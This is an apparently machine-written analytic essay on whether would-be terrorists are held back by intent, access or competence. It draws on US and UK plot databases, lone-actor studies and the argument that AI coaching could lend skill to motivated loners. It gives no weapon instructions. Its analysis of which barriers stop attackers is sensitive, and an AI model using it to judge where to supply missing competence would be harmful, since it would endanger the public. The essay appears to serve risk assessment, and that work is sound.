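# Which attackers are held back by competence rather than intent or access

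## Intent, access and competence: how to tell which one stops an attacker

Researchers who study terrorism and mass violence usually explain why an attack did or didn't happen by asking what a person wanted to do, what they could get hold of, and how well they could use it. *Countering Terrorism* (Martha Crenshaw and Gary LaFree, Brookings, 2016) starts from the fact that most terrorist attempts fail or are foiled, so studying only the successful ones gives an incomplete picture of the threat.

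Why would-be attackers fail affects how much better advice would help them. If they mostly cannot get materials, then controls on materials protect the public, and better advice would help an attacker little. If they mostly bungle the job, part of the public's safety depends on their incompetence, and anything that makes them more capable will reduce that safety. Artificial intelligence has revived the question because a system that can coach a beginner through a difficult task increases competence first.

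*Intent* is the settled wish to carry out an attack of a given kind and scale, including the will to see it through. The definition includes scale because someone may want for years to kill one official without ever wanting to kill ten thousand strangers. *Access* is the ability to obtain the materials, weapons, money and places an attack needs. *Competence* is the ability to turn intent and access into a working attack.

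Security analysts have long used three similar categories, but they define them differently. *Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023), a framework from the research organisation RAND for assessing foreign jihadist threats, sorts threats by intent, capability and access. It divides intent into the desire for an attack on some target, perhaps only vaguely defined, and the operational decision to attempt it, which depends on how a group rates its risks and its chances of success. Access in this framework means access to the target, and weapons and money count as capabilities. The difference matters when judging whether advice and training would help a group. A group with expert members but no materials lacks capability in the RAND scheme. Under the definitions above, it has competence but lacks access, so instruction alone will not help it.

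### The kinds of competence

Competence includes the technical skill to make a weapon work, which is what people often picture. An attacker also needs the practical judgement to choose a feasible plan and notice when it is going wrong, the tradecraft to prepare without being noticed, and, unless working alone, enough organisation to divide the work and keep the group together. Attackers also need the patience to finish, which overlaps with intent. Someone who still wants to attack but cannot keep up months of dull and frustrating work lacks a kind of competence, though an outsider will often be unable to tell them from someone who has lost the intent.

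An attacker can have one of these abilities and lack another. The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts for *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010). In his comparison of two British plots, the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 had far more schooling than the petty criminals who killed 56 people on London's trains and a bus in 2005, but less of the skill an attack requires. Combat experience can be an equally poor guide to competence. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the hijackers of September 11, 2001, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, yet they needed help to rent an apartment in southern California and could not manage the pilot training that al-Qaeda had planned for them. The men who replaced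 them as pilots had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country.

Part of the explanation is the form the knowledge takes. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how terrorist groups learn, separates *explicit knowledge*, which people can write down as instructions, from *tacit knowledge*, which comes with practice and is hard to put in writing. A blueprint is explicit knowledge, while a feel for when a procedure is about to go wrong and the military intuition behind a sound plan are tacit. A group can easily get explicit knowledge from a willing source, but tacit knowledge is hard to transfer even between groups that want to share it. The Provisional IRA, the republican armed group in Northern Ireland, began building its own mortars with help from military reference books. The early ones flew far off course, failed to explode, or killed the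 people firing them, and the group needed years of trial and error before it could use them in its most notorious attacks.

Kenney makes nearly the same distinction with two Greek words, *techne* for what a manual can teach and *métis* for what only practice can teach. He adds that métis is local, so what works in Afghanistan may be useless in London. He also describes a recurring problem in such plots, which is that a group has to practise to become good at violence, but neighbours and police notice the practice. Some trainers let recruits fire their weapons only on the last day of a course, which kept the course secret but left the recruits with little practice.

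### Finding the binding constraint

To see where each constraint does its work, it helps to write the danger as a product. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a form that is standard in risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the amount of harm a successful attempt causes. Expected harm is the product of all three, so doubling any of them doubles the expected harm, and a term close to zero keeps it small even when the others are large.

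Intent mainly affects the attempt rate, while access and competence mainly affect the success rate. Access and competence also cap severity, since a group that can manage only a crude weapon will do limited damage even if its attack succeeds. Greater competence can also raise the number of attempts, because people are less likely to try something they expect to fail at. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably increase both attempts and successes. They are less sure about severity, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

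The *binding constraint* is the factor whose removal, with the others unchanged, would most raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose two attackers both have firm intent, and each must get materials, carry out the attack and stay undetected until it happens. The unskilled attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting the materials but only a 0.05 chance of carrying out the attack. The unsupplied attacker has a 0.8 chance of carrying out the attack but only a 0.02 chance of getting the materials. Each has a 0.5 chance of staying undetected.

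| | Materials | Execution | Undetected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attacker | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Unskilled attacker after execution rises to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Unsupplied attacker | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Unsupplied attacker with perfect execution | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Better execution raises the unskilled attacker's chance tenfold, from about 1 in 44 to better than 1 in 5. Perfect execution raises the unsupplied attacker's chance only from 1 in 125 to 1 in 100, while providing the materials instead raises it to 2 in 5. In general, raising a factor from *p* to certainty multiplies the overall chance by 1/*p*, so the smallest factor offers the largest possible gain. Which factor is smallest can change as the attacker improves. Once the unskilled attacker's execution has reached 0.5, it is no more of an obstacle than detection, and perfecting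 either one would only double the overall chance.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. Uplift in execution makes the unskilled attacker a serious danger but barely changes the danger from the unsupplied one. Suppose ten people like the unskilled attacker try each year and each success kills twenty. The expected toll is 4.5 deaths a year before the uplift and 45 after it. If the better odds also tempt ten more people to try each year, the expected toll rises to 90.

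Real factors are less independent than those in the table. Practice might double the unskilled attacker's chance of execution to 0.1 but cut the chance of staying undetected to 0.2. The overall chance would then fall from 0.0225 to 0.018. This is an example of Kenney's bind, and it is why Kempkey and colleagues think AI advice differs from older sources of help, because AI adapts to the person asking, as a human adviser would, while still letting that person work alone.

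The more steps an attack requires, the greater a strong attacker's advantage over a weak one. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a series of independent steps, with an actor's chance of success at each step rising along an S-shaped curve as the actor's power increases. Weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones in the model, but if an attack did happen, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

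Suppose, for example, that a weak actor has a 0.5 chance of success at each step and a strong one has 0.9. Over ten steps, the weak actor succeeds about once in a thousand tries and the strong one about once in three, so a hundred weak actors together pose less of a threat than one strong actor. Over two steps, the chances are 0.25 and 0.81, and the hundred weak actors account for nearly all the successes. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, making it the binding constraint. That step can differ between *actor classes*, which are groups of possible attackers with similar skill, resources and organisation. For example, a trained insider and an angry teenager face the same steps but are held back by different ones.

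### Why failures are hard to read

Analysts have to work from surviving records of plots and outcomes rather than known probabilities, and those records often omit the cause of a failure.

The usual first step is to separate the *foiled plot*, which someone else stopped (police, an informant or a bystander, for example), from the *failed plot*, which came to nothing because the plotters made a mistake, their weapon did not work or they changed their minds. But a plot can be partly both, so Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017) rightly code "failed" and "foiled" independently in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*. For example, a bomb may fail to go off and a bystander may then tackle the bomber.

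A foiled plot is weak evidence about an attacker's technical skill. When police arrest a plotter in the first month, nobody learns whether the weapon would have worked. The arrest may reflect another kind of incompetence, since unpractised people make mistakes that alert officers notice, or it may just reflect a well-placed informant. RAND's *Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail* (2009) explains outcomes by the match between a group's capabilities and resources, the requirements of the operation, and the security measures in the way. On this view, competence is always relative to a particular task and particular defences, so a group that fails at one operation might have managed an easier one with the same skills.

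A simple weapon doesn't by itself show that an attacker lacked competence. An attacker who uses a knife may have switched to it because the preferred method was too hard, which is called *substitution*, or may have wanted nothing more because a knife suited the purpose. Historians of terrorism have noticed that modern terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and bombs. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) argues that a group's goals help explain which of these it uses, as does its size, which stands in for its resources.

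For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. One answer was that biological weapons are hard to make, which means competence is the obstacle. The other was that they are bad weapons: nobody can time or aim a contagious disease, and it may harm the attacker's own side, so a more conventional method serves almost any real objective better. In that case, the obstacle is intent. The rarity of past attacks fits both explanations, so we can tell them apart only when something changes, such as the work becoming easier. Attempts should then increase if difficulty has been the main obstacle, but stay rare if most attackers see no use for the weapon.

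People who wanted to kill thousands but realized they could not, and so never began, are the hardest to count because they leave no plot to record. A database of plots therefore cannot show whether a lack of skill has prevented many more attacks than the recorded failures suggest, or hardly any more. The most informative cases are those in which the attackers had the intent, money and materials, nobody stopped them in time, and the attack still went wrong. There are few such cases, and the best known is that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

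### The argument about empowered individuals

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised public alarm about competence with his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials, protected information or large-scale activities. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of these: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Their products could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy feared that individuals and small groups would become able to cause mass destruction. He was grateful that Theodore Kaczynski, the American who sent mail bombs for 17 years, had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

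In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up Joy's essay and applied its argument directly to AI. His version is roughly as follows.

1. Destruction on a very large scale requires both motive and ability.
2. Ability is scarce. The materials for a biological weapon have become easier to get, but making one still takes enormous expertise.
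3. Those who have the ability seldom have the motive. A person with the training to cause a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a great deal to lose. Ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.
4. Powerful AI will give the ability to people who lack it. Amodei has in mind more than answers to questions: a system that walks someone of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, and helps when a step goes wrong.
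5. The link between ability and restraint then breaks. The disturbed loner who wants to kill but lacks discipline or skill rises to the level of the expert.
6. There may be many such people, and if killing millions becomes easy, sooner or later one of them will do it.

Amodei concludes that, over a few years and across millions of people, there is a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. He treats skilled people with a motive, such as Kaczynski, as rare exceptions. He also addresses the objection that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, whatever the relation between ability and motive in the general population. The perpetrators of crimes that demand little ability, such as school shootings, look different.

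The scarcity of ability matters more to the argument than the negative correlation between ability and motive. Suppose that, among a million people, one in a thousand has the ability to commit some terrible act and one in ten thousand has the motive. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If able people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, it is about 0.01. If everyone had the ability, it would be 100 in either case. That is a thousandfold increase without the correlation and about a ten-thousandfold increase with it.

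All of this assumes that the hundred people with the motive would persist once they had the ability, though Amodei acknowledges that many disturbed people might not. It also assumes that they are more like an attacker who lacks skill than one who lacks materials. Joy, in his sentence about knowledge, in effect treats the chance of getting materials as close to 1, while Amodei's loner has a chance of execution close to 0 until AI raises it.

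## Extremist plots in the United States: how many failed, were foiled or succeeded

Amodei assumes that many people already want to kill on a large scale and that most of them lack the skill. Records of past plots offer a rough check on the claim about skill because they show how far people with a motive got and what stopped them. Some of the most detailed records cover the United States, where court documents and news reports describe even unsuccessful plots.

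### What the databases count

Political scientists usually study terrorism through lists of attacks. One standard list, the Global Terrorism Database from the University of Maryland's START research centre, holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Under START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an event qualifies only if the attackers were "out the door" and on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies are not enough. The database therefore includes attacks in which the bomb fails to explode but omits plots that end when police arrest the group a week beforehand.

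In this database, an attack succeeds if it takes place, whatever harm it does and whether or not it helps the attackers' cause. A bombing succeeds if the device detonates, even if it misses its target. An armed assault succeeds if it hits a person or property. An assassination succeeds only if the intended victim dies, so a gunman who kills five bodyguards but misses the minister has failed. START treats chemical and biological attacks as unarmed assaults, which succeed only if they injure someone. A success rate from the database is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a bomb that broke some windows counts the same as one that killed dozens.

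Counts of completed attacks omit plots that failed or were foiled, which is a problem for anyone studying competence. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the tendency of plots to derail "plot attrition" and argue that it makes completed attacks an imperfect measure of terrorist activity. If a country records few bombings, perhaps few people tried, or perhaps many tried and the police or their own mistakes stopped them early.

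### How the plots in PIRUS-Plots ended

In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) built PIRUS-Plots, a dataset that includes the plots a list of attacks leaves out. They started with an existing START database, Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS), which describes extremists who radicalised in the country. They took the 2,623 people in it who had committed their crimes between 1990 and 2021, and used court records, news reports and other public sources to identify 1,433 crimes in which these people took part.

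To be included, a plot had to be premeditated and ideologically motivated, and at least one person had to have taken a practical step, such as trying to get a weapon or watching a target. Threats alone did not count. The researchers classed 232 of the crimes as financial and 243 as property crimes, in which the perpetrators tried not to hurt anyone. Another 284 were low-casualty plots, meant to harm fewer than four people, and 674 were mass-casualty plots, meant to kill or injure four or more. The counts exclude the attacks of September 11, 2001, because foreign operatives carried them out.

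A plot counts as foiled if law enforcement disrupted it before anyone could try to use a weapon. It counts as failed if someone tried to use a weapon but could not, because of an error or a malfunction. Plotters who changed their minds are probably scarce in the data, since people entered it through an arrest, a charge or a conviction, which someone who quietly gives up seldom faces. Jensen and colleagues use two measures of success. Under the looser one, an attack succeeds if the attacker used a weapon. Under the stricter one, the attack must reach its immediate goal, which for a mass-casualty plot means killing or injuring at least four people.

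| | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crimes | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Low-casualty plots | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Mass-casualty plots | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |

The first three columns add up to 100%, and the last is a subset of the third. The percentages mean that police stopped about 430 of the 674 mass-casualty plots before anyone tried to use a weapon, which left 244 attempts. The attacker or the weapon failed in 56 of those. In the other 188, the attackers used a weapon, and 61 of these attacks killed or injured at least four people.

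The 56 failures are the plainest evidence of missing technical skill. They make up 23% of the attempts, about twice the rate for low-casualty plots (12%) and property crimes (11%). Attacks fell short more often after the attacker had used a weapon, as two-thirds of these 188 attacks killed or injured fewer than four people. Low-casualty attackers who used a weapon reached their goal almost nine times in ten, and people attacking property nearly always did.

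By the method of multiplying chances used in the previous section, execution constrained mass-casualty plots more than police did, even though most of the plots ended because someone stopped them. A plot had a 0.36 chance of getting as far as an attempt and then a 0.25 chance of reaching its goal, or about 0.09 overall. The overall rate would have been 2.8 times as high if police had stopped nobody and the foiled plotters had done as well as the rest, and 4 times as high if every attempt had reached its goal.

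That calculation probably overstates the role of skill. The 0.25 also reflects luck, victims who escaped or fought back, and how fast help arrived. For plots that hurt fewer than four people, Jensen and colleagues sometimes had to infer from the target and the weapon that the plotters had intended to hurt more. The calculation could also understate the role of skill, because the foiled plots probably included more of the complicated ones, and their plotters might have done worse than the people who weren't stopped. The share of foiled plots looks solid. START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (2023), a brief that counted only 439 mass-casualty plots over the same years, put it at 67.2%.

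Some of the 430 foiled plots also reflect a lack of competence, because keeping a plot secret is a skill. Members of the public alerted police to about a third of the foiled mass-casualty plots, and friends or relatives to nearly another tenth. Informants and undercover officers uncovered about a quarter, and surveillance very few. Jensen and colleagues conclude that many plotters caused their own arrest by letting their plans slip to family, friends or acquaintances. Plotters may also talk because their intent is wavering, and the record of a plot rarely shows whether they were careless or having doubts.

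### What went with success

Jensen and colleagues used logistic regression to see which features of violent plots were associated with success. They treated each person in each plot as a separate case, so a plot with five known members counts five times. The plot led to the use of a weapon in 30% of the 1,532 cases and reached its goal in 19%.

The model's results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio multiplies those odds. The last column below shows how each ratio would change a 30% chance that a plot ends in the use of a weapon.

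| Feature of the plot | Odds ratio | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Person acquired a weapon | 9.93 | 81% |
| Person trained for the plot | 0.81 (not significant) | 26% |
| Difficult plot (a bombing or an assassination) | 0.18 | 7% |
| Bystander tipped off police | 0.08 | 3% |
| Informant knew of the plot | 0.07 | 3% |

Acquiring a weapon multiplies a plot's odds of success by almost ten, but it would raise a 30% chance of success by a factor of less than three. The report's summary describes such plots as close to ten times more likely to succeed, which is correct for the odds but overstates the change in probability.

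Much of the figure for weapons follows from the definition of success, which requires someone to use a weapon and therefore to have one. The figure doesn't show that access was the main obstacle. The person had acquired a weapon in 86% of the pairs, and even if every successful attacker was among them, only about 35% of those with a weapon succeeded. Getting a weapon was not the step that stopped most people in the dataset. The weapons were often guns, however, so this is weak evidence about access to rarer weapons.

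Difficult plots had less than a fifth of the odds of success that other plots had, even when the model controlled for informants and tips. Difficulty is the model's closest measure of the skill a plot demanded, although assassinations can also fail because the target is well protected. Informants and tips were associated with even lower odds of success, which is consistent with the large share of foiled plots. These associations may not be due entirely to police work, since police may find it easier to get an informant close to careless plotters.

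### Why training shows no clear effect

If competence holds attackers back, those who trained should have done better. The estimated odds ratio of 0.81 is no evidence of that, but its standard error of 0.37 implies a 95% range from roughly 0.33 to 2. The data are consistent with training cutting the odds by two-thirds or doubling them, so they cannot show that skill makes no difference.

The way training was recorded could also hide a real benefit. Jensen and colleagues noted only whether someone had training, not its length or quality. Firing a gun at an unprotected crowd takes little instruction, so training might affect how much harm an attack does more than whether it happens. On the stricter measure of success, however, the ratio for training is 0.65, again not significant. Military experience, another rough sign of skill, has a ratio of 0.67 for using a weapon and 1.74 for reaching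 the goal, and chance could explain both.

Training may both help attackers and expose them, as Kenney described. People who train may also attempt harder attacks. In the regression, the odds ratio for training is 0.42 when the model includes only facts about the attackers and their preparations, and rises to 0.81 when it also includes targets, informants, tips and the type of plot. This rise would be expected if people who trained were more likely to attract police attention or choose difficult plots, but neither odds ratio is statistically significant.

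The jihadist plots that Crenshaw and colleagues studied give the exposure explanation less support. Of the 114 plots for which they could identify the stage of discovery, only one was first discovered during practice and training. More than half were discovered earlier, when the plotters communicated their intentions. Training may still have given police more evidence against people they were already watching.

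### Jihadist plots from 1993 to 2017

Crenshaw and colleagues' dataset covers fewer plots than PIRUS-Plots, 121 jihadist plots against the United States, but it follows each one through its stages. Police, informants or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots. Fifteen succeeded completely, and another ten partly succeeded. The plotters' own failures played a part in only 16 plots, or 13%. Six of those failed completely, three also partly succeeded, and in the other seven somebody also intervened.

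Most plotters never reached the point where their skill would have mattered, which helps explain why only 16 plots failed in a movement with such a poor record of success. Of the 61 plots discovered when the plotters first communicated their intent, 13 went no further, and police stopped another 21 while the plotters were trying to acquire the means.

Police let 12 of those 61 plots run to the final stage. Most of the 12 were stings, in which undercover officers supplied weapons that could not work and waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set them off. A sting gives good evidence of intent, because the suspect believed the attack was real. It gives almost no evidence of access or competence, because the police provided the weapon. Critics say some stings amount to entrapment. If they are right, the foiled plots include some by people who could not have mounted an attack on their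 own.

The comparison between weapons has a similar weakness. Almost half of the 121 plots used or would have used explosives, and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones. This may be partly because bombs are harder to make and take longer to prepare, which gives police more time. Part of the difference may also come from how the police ran their stings, since an attempt to set off a dummy bomb from an undercover officer counts as a foiled bombing.

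### The move to guns and unguarded targets

American extremists have moved away from the methods that fail most. In PIRUS-Plots, the share of events involving explosives fell from nearly half in the 2000s to 31.5% in 2011 to 2021, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled. Guns now feature in most extremist crimes. Private citizens and publicly accessible property were the target in 20.6% of events in the 1990s, 55% in the 2000s and about half after that. Preparation also became shorter, and in the latest decade 90% of perpetrators attacked or were arrested less than a year after choosing a target.

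The failure rate rose and fell with the use of explosives. Failed attacks made up 5.1% of outcomes in the 1990s, 16.2% in the 2000s, when bomb plots peaked, and 5.8% from 2011 to 2021. Among cases in which someone tried to use a weapon, failures fell from 28% in the 2000s to 13% in the following decade. As failures fell, police foiled more plots, raising the foiled share from 42.3% to 55.7% of outcomes, while the share of plots that reached their goal stayed at about 25%.

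This pattern would be expected if many attackers found bombs too hard and used guns instead. Jensen and colleagues point out that Americans can usually buy a gun legally without arousing suspicion, and many plotters already own one. Explosives have to be acquired, assembled and stored, and someone could notice at each step. Attackers who choose guns therefore avoid problems of access and secrecy as well as technical skill, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which of the three mattered most.

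The trend also does not prove that any attacker switched from bombs to guns, because it compares different people in different decades. Extremist movements differ in the types of attack they prefer. About 60% of white supremacist plots in the dataset were armed assaults, whereas more than half of the jihadist and anti-government plots involved bombings. A change in which movements were active would alter the overall mix even if no attacker had given up on bombing. Some attackers may also have wanted a gun from the start.

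If technical skill becomes easier to get, someone who chose a gun because a bomb was too hard might return to the bomb, but someone who preferred the gun would have no reason to. Plot totals don't show why attackers chose a gun. Researchers would need evidence about individual plots, such as letters, notes or confessions in which attackers say what they first had in mind.

### Figures for 2023 to 2025

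START has since begun a broader database that adds school and workplace violence, premeditated hate crimes and mass violence over personal grievances. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025) covers 1,306 incidents from January 2023 to July 2024. Of the 317 that qualified as terrorism, 56.8% were foiled plots, 41% were successful attacks and 2.2% were failed attacks. Foiled plots made up 75% of school cases but only 27.4% of workplace cases, and failed attacks were rare in both settings. That gap would be easier to explain by differences in how often someone notices and reports a plot than by differences in skill.

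START concludes that when plots do not succeed, it is overwhelmingly because police or bystanders intervened, and seldom because the attackers made an error. This accurately describes how the plots ended, but leaves open whether the people in the foiled plots could have carried them out. The threshold for success is also low, as it is in the older databases. About 130 of the 317 terrorism incidents were successful attacks, and all 317 together killed 41 people.

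*Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026), a later brief with the same title, extends the count to 2,976 incidents by the end of 2025. HSToday's summary of the brief, *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*, puts the share of foiled plots at 42.3%. Firearms appeared in nearly 57% of incidents, followed by incendiary devices and explosives. Nearly half of the perpetrators intended to kill or injure at least four people, but only 26.2% of incidents hurt anyone. Terrorism incidents rose from 256 in 2023 to 332 in 2025.

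The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, uses narrower criteria and finds far fewer cases, but the weapons are much the same. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, with firearms in 69% of the incidents, explosives in 23% and vehicles in 8%. The attacks killed 50 people. On New Year's Day in New Orleans, a man used a vehicle to kill 14 of them and injure 57 other people, which required no skill in making weapons. In June, someone tried and failed to use a homemade incendiary device against a Department of Homeland Security building in Nebraska.

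## Attackers who act alone

The driver in New Orleans acted alone, and he accounted for more than a quarter of the deaths in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count for 2025. A *lone actor* plans and carries out an attack without accomplices, so they have nobody to supply a missing skill or question a bad plan. If competence limits attackers, lone actors should fail more often than groups, but two studies that compared them reached opposite results.

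### Two completion rates

Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024) coded specialist risk assessments of 143 convicted attackers for *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*. "Attackers" here includes people whom police arrested before they could strike. *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024) reports that 30% of the 44 lone attackers completed their attacks, compared with 40% of the 20 people who worked in pairs and 41% of the 79 in larger groups. Crenshaw and colleagues, however, found that lone plotters did better than teams in American jihadist plots from 1993 to 2017. Those they classed as true or possible "lone wolves" had at least some success in 63.2% of cases.

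The British gap could easily be due to chance. The percentages correspond to about 13 of the 44 lone attackers and 32 of the 79 group members. With samples that small, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of lone attackers to 28 points in favour of groups. The true range is wider because this study, like the regression on PIRUS-Plots, counts each member of a plot separately.

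The American figure depends heavily on how a true lone wolf is defined. The plotter must have had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or with anyone they took for a fellow believer. About 81 of the 121 plots involved a single person, but only about 17 met this definition. It excludes people who confided in an informant or undercover officer posing as an ally. Informants were the main reason for disruption in 28.7% of the foiled plots, second only to surveillance, so the category over-represents people who had avoided one of the most common routes to arrest.

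Counting everyone who plotted alone gives a much lower rate. Of the 121 plots, 25 had any success. Even if all 25 were the work of people acting alone, the success rate for single plotters would be 25 out of 81, or 31%. The true rate must be lower, because two brothers carried out at least one of the successful plots, the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. On this count, Americans who plotted alone did no better than the British lone attackers.

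The British rates are probably too low, for a different reason. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) point out in *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, an earlier report on the same kind of records, that a sample of convicted offenders omits people who died in their attacks or escaped arrest. In HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir found that the attacker died in about 37% of 923 lone-actor attacks from 2010 to 2024 and escaped in another 21%. Half of the 923 attacks took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so the shares for Britain may be quite different. A sample of convicted offenders also omits group attackers who died, such as the four men who bombed London's transport in 2005.

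### Less able, or choosing easier attacks

A completion rate also depends on both the attackers' ability and the difficulty of the attacks they attempt. Suppose that lone attackers are worse than groups at both simple and complex attacks, completing 50% of simple ones and 10% of complex ones, while groups complete 60% and 20%. If nine in ten lone attackers choose simple attacks and eight in ten groups choose complex ones, lone attackers will complete 46% of their attacks and groups only 28%. If six in ten lone attackers choose complex attacks and groups divide evenly, the rates become 26% for lone attackers and 40% for groups, even though nobody's ability has changed.

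*Who Commits Terrorism Alone* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) reviews research showing that lone attackers prepare less than groups and more often use guns instead of explosives. Their plots also seem more likely to reach the point of attack, because complex group plots are easier to detect.

England and Wales may be closer to the second. The 2022 report does not compare lone attackers with groups directly, but it divides 137 attackers by how they became extremists, which is a rough substitute. Among all the convicted extremists in the report, 85% of those who radicalised mostly online acted alone, and 86% of those who radicalised mostly offline belonged to a group.

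| How the attackers radicalised | Number | Plot involved a bomb | Began the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly online | 17 | 65% | 29% | 18% |
| Online and offline | 65 | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| Mostly offline | 55 | 49% | 66% | 58% |

The attackers who radicalised online were the most likely to plan a bombing and the least likely to complete an attack, though there were only 17 of them. In every row of the table, fewer than one in ten plots involved guns, which suggests that most of these people lacked an easy and deadly option that many Americans have. The offline attackers had a high completion rate partly because some planned easier crimes, with 13% planning vandalism or other criminal damage and 15% an unarmed assault. The groups may also have benefited from timing. Kenyon and colleagues found that group attacks had become less prominent over the years and lone attacks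 more so, so many of the lone attackers were plotting when police were paying closer attention to the internet.

The psychologists and probation officers who wrote the risk assessments could judge ability more directly, since most of them had interviewed the offender. They rated each person's engagement with a cause, intent and capability at the time of the crime. In the 2024 study, Kenyon and colleagues found no differences between lone attackers, pairs and groups in these professionals' assessments of risk. The capability rating is an imperfect measure of competence, because it combines personal skills with criminal history and access to networks, money and equipment. A sample of 143 could also be too small to detect a moderate difference. Even so, these assessments give little reason to think lone attackers are much less able than people in groups.

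### Why lone attackers kill more people in the United States

The comparison of death tolls also depends on the country. In *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, Phillips (2015) compared attacks in fifteen developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally far deadlier than attacks by others, but in the United States lone attackers were usually deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, which makes organised plots hard to carry out and so would make lone attackers look more dangerous by comparison. Easy access to guns could produce the same pattern by making up for skills that lone attackers lack.

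Turner, Chermak and Freilich studied 230 fatal extremist attacks in the United States. They chose only fatal attacks so that they could compare attackers who all meant to kill. After adjusting for weapon type and other factors, they found that members of formal or informal groups caused about 0.6 deaths for every death a lone attacker caused. When they counted injuries as well as deaths, the figure fell to about 0.3. Most of the differences in deaths alone were marginal. Like other counts of completed attacks, the study leaves out failures, so it can show how much harm successful killers do but not how likely a person acting alone is to succeed in killing.

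### Preparation, training and weapons

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of how lone actors prepare. The researchers started with the 119 lone actors studied in *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), kept the best-documented cases and added a dozen others, for a total of 55 people in Europe and North America. Of these, 74% launched an attack. That share is a poor estimate for lone actors in general, because an attack that happens generates far more documents than one that doesn't.

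At least 71% of the 55 had some sort of plan, and only 11% acted on the spur of the moment. Far fewer worked on their skills. Guns were the most common weapon, at 62%, and 44% tried to make explosives, but only 15% had a military or paramilitary background, 35% took firearms training and 33% practised shooting on their own. Information on training and practice was missing for about a third of the cases, so the true shares could be a good deal higher. Although these people are classed as acting alone, 29% had help from others in preparing, in some cases advice on making weapons.

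Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited expertise with weapons may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. That is plausible, but they did not compare trained and untrained members of their sample, and training showed no clear effect in the PIRUS-Plots data.

Most of the lone attacks in Cengiz and Karademir's data did little harm. Someone died in 28% of the 923 incidents, and the average incident caused about one death and 4.4 injuries. Attackers most often used knives and other hand-held weapons, followed by pistols, explosives, vehicles and rifles. Many of the knife and pistol attacks hurt nobody or caused only minor injuries. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, a study based on the Global Terrorism Database, likewise found that most edged-weapon attacks had one or two casualties.

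Rifles, explosives and vehicles were the most lethal of these weapons, and of the three only explosives require an attacker to build something. Explosives probably look more effective than they are, because the dataset omits people arrested while still making a bomb. Anders Breivik, who attacked Norway in 2011, is a rare lone actor who carried out both a bombing and a shooting on the same day. According to CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, his bomb in Oslo killed 8 people and his shooting on Utøya killed 69.

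*Lone Actor Terrorism* (Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall, 2022) summarises several studies that found lone attackers mostly use whatever weapon is to hand. The evidence above does not show that they choose the weapon with which they could kill the most people.

### Columbine, 1999

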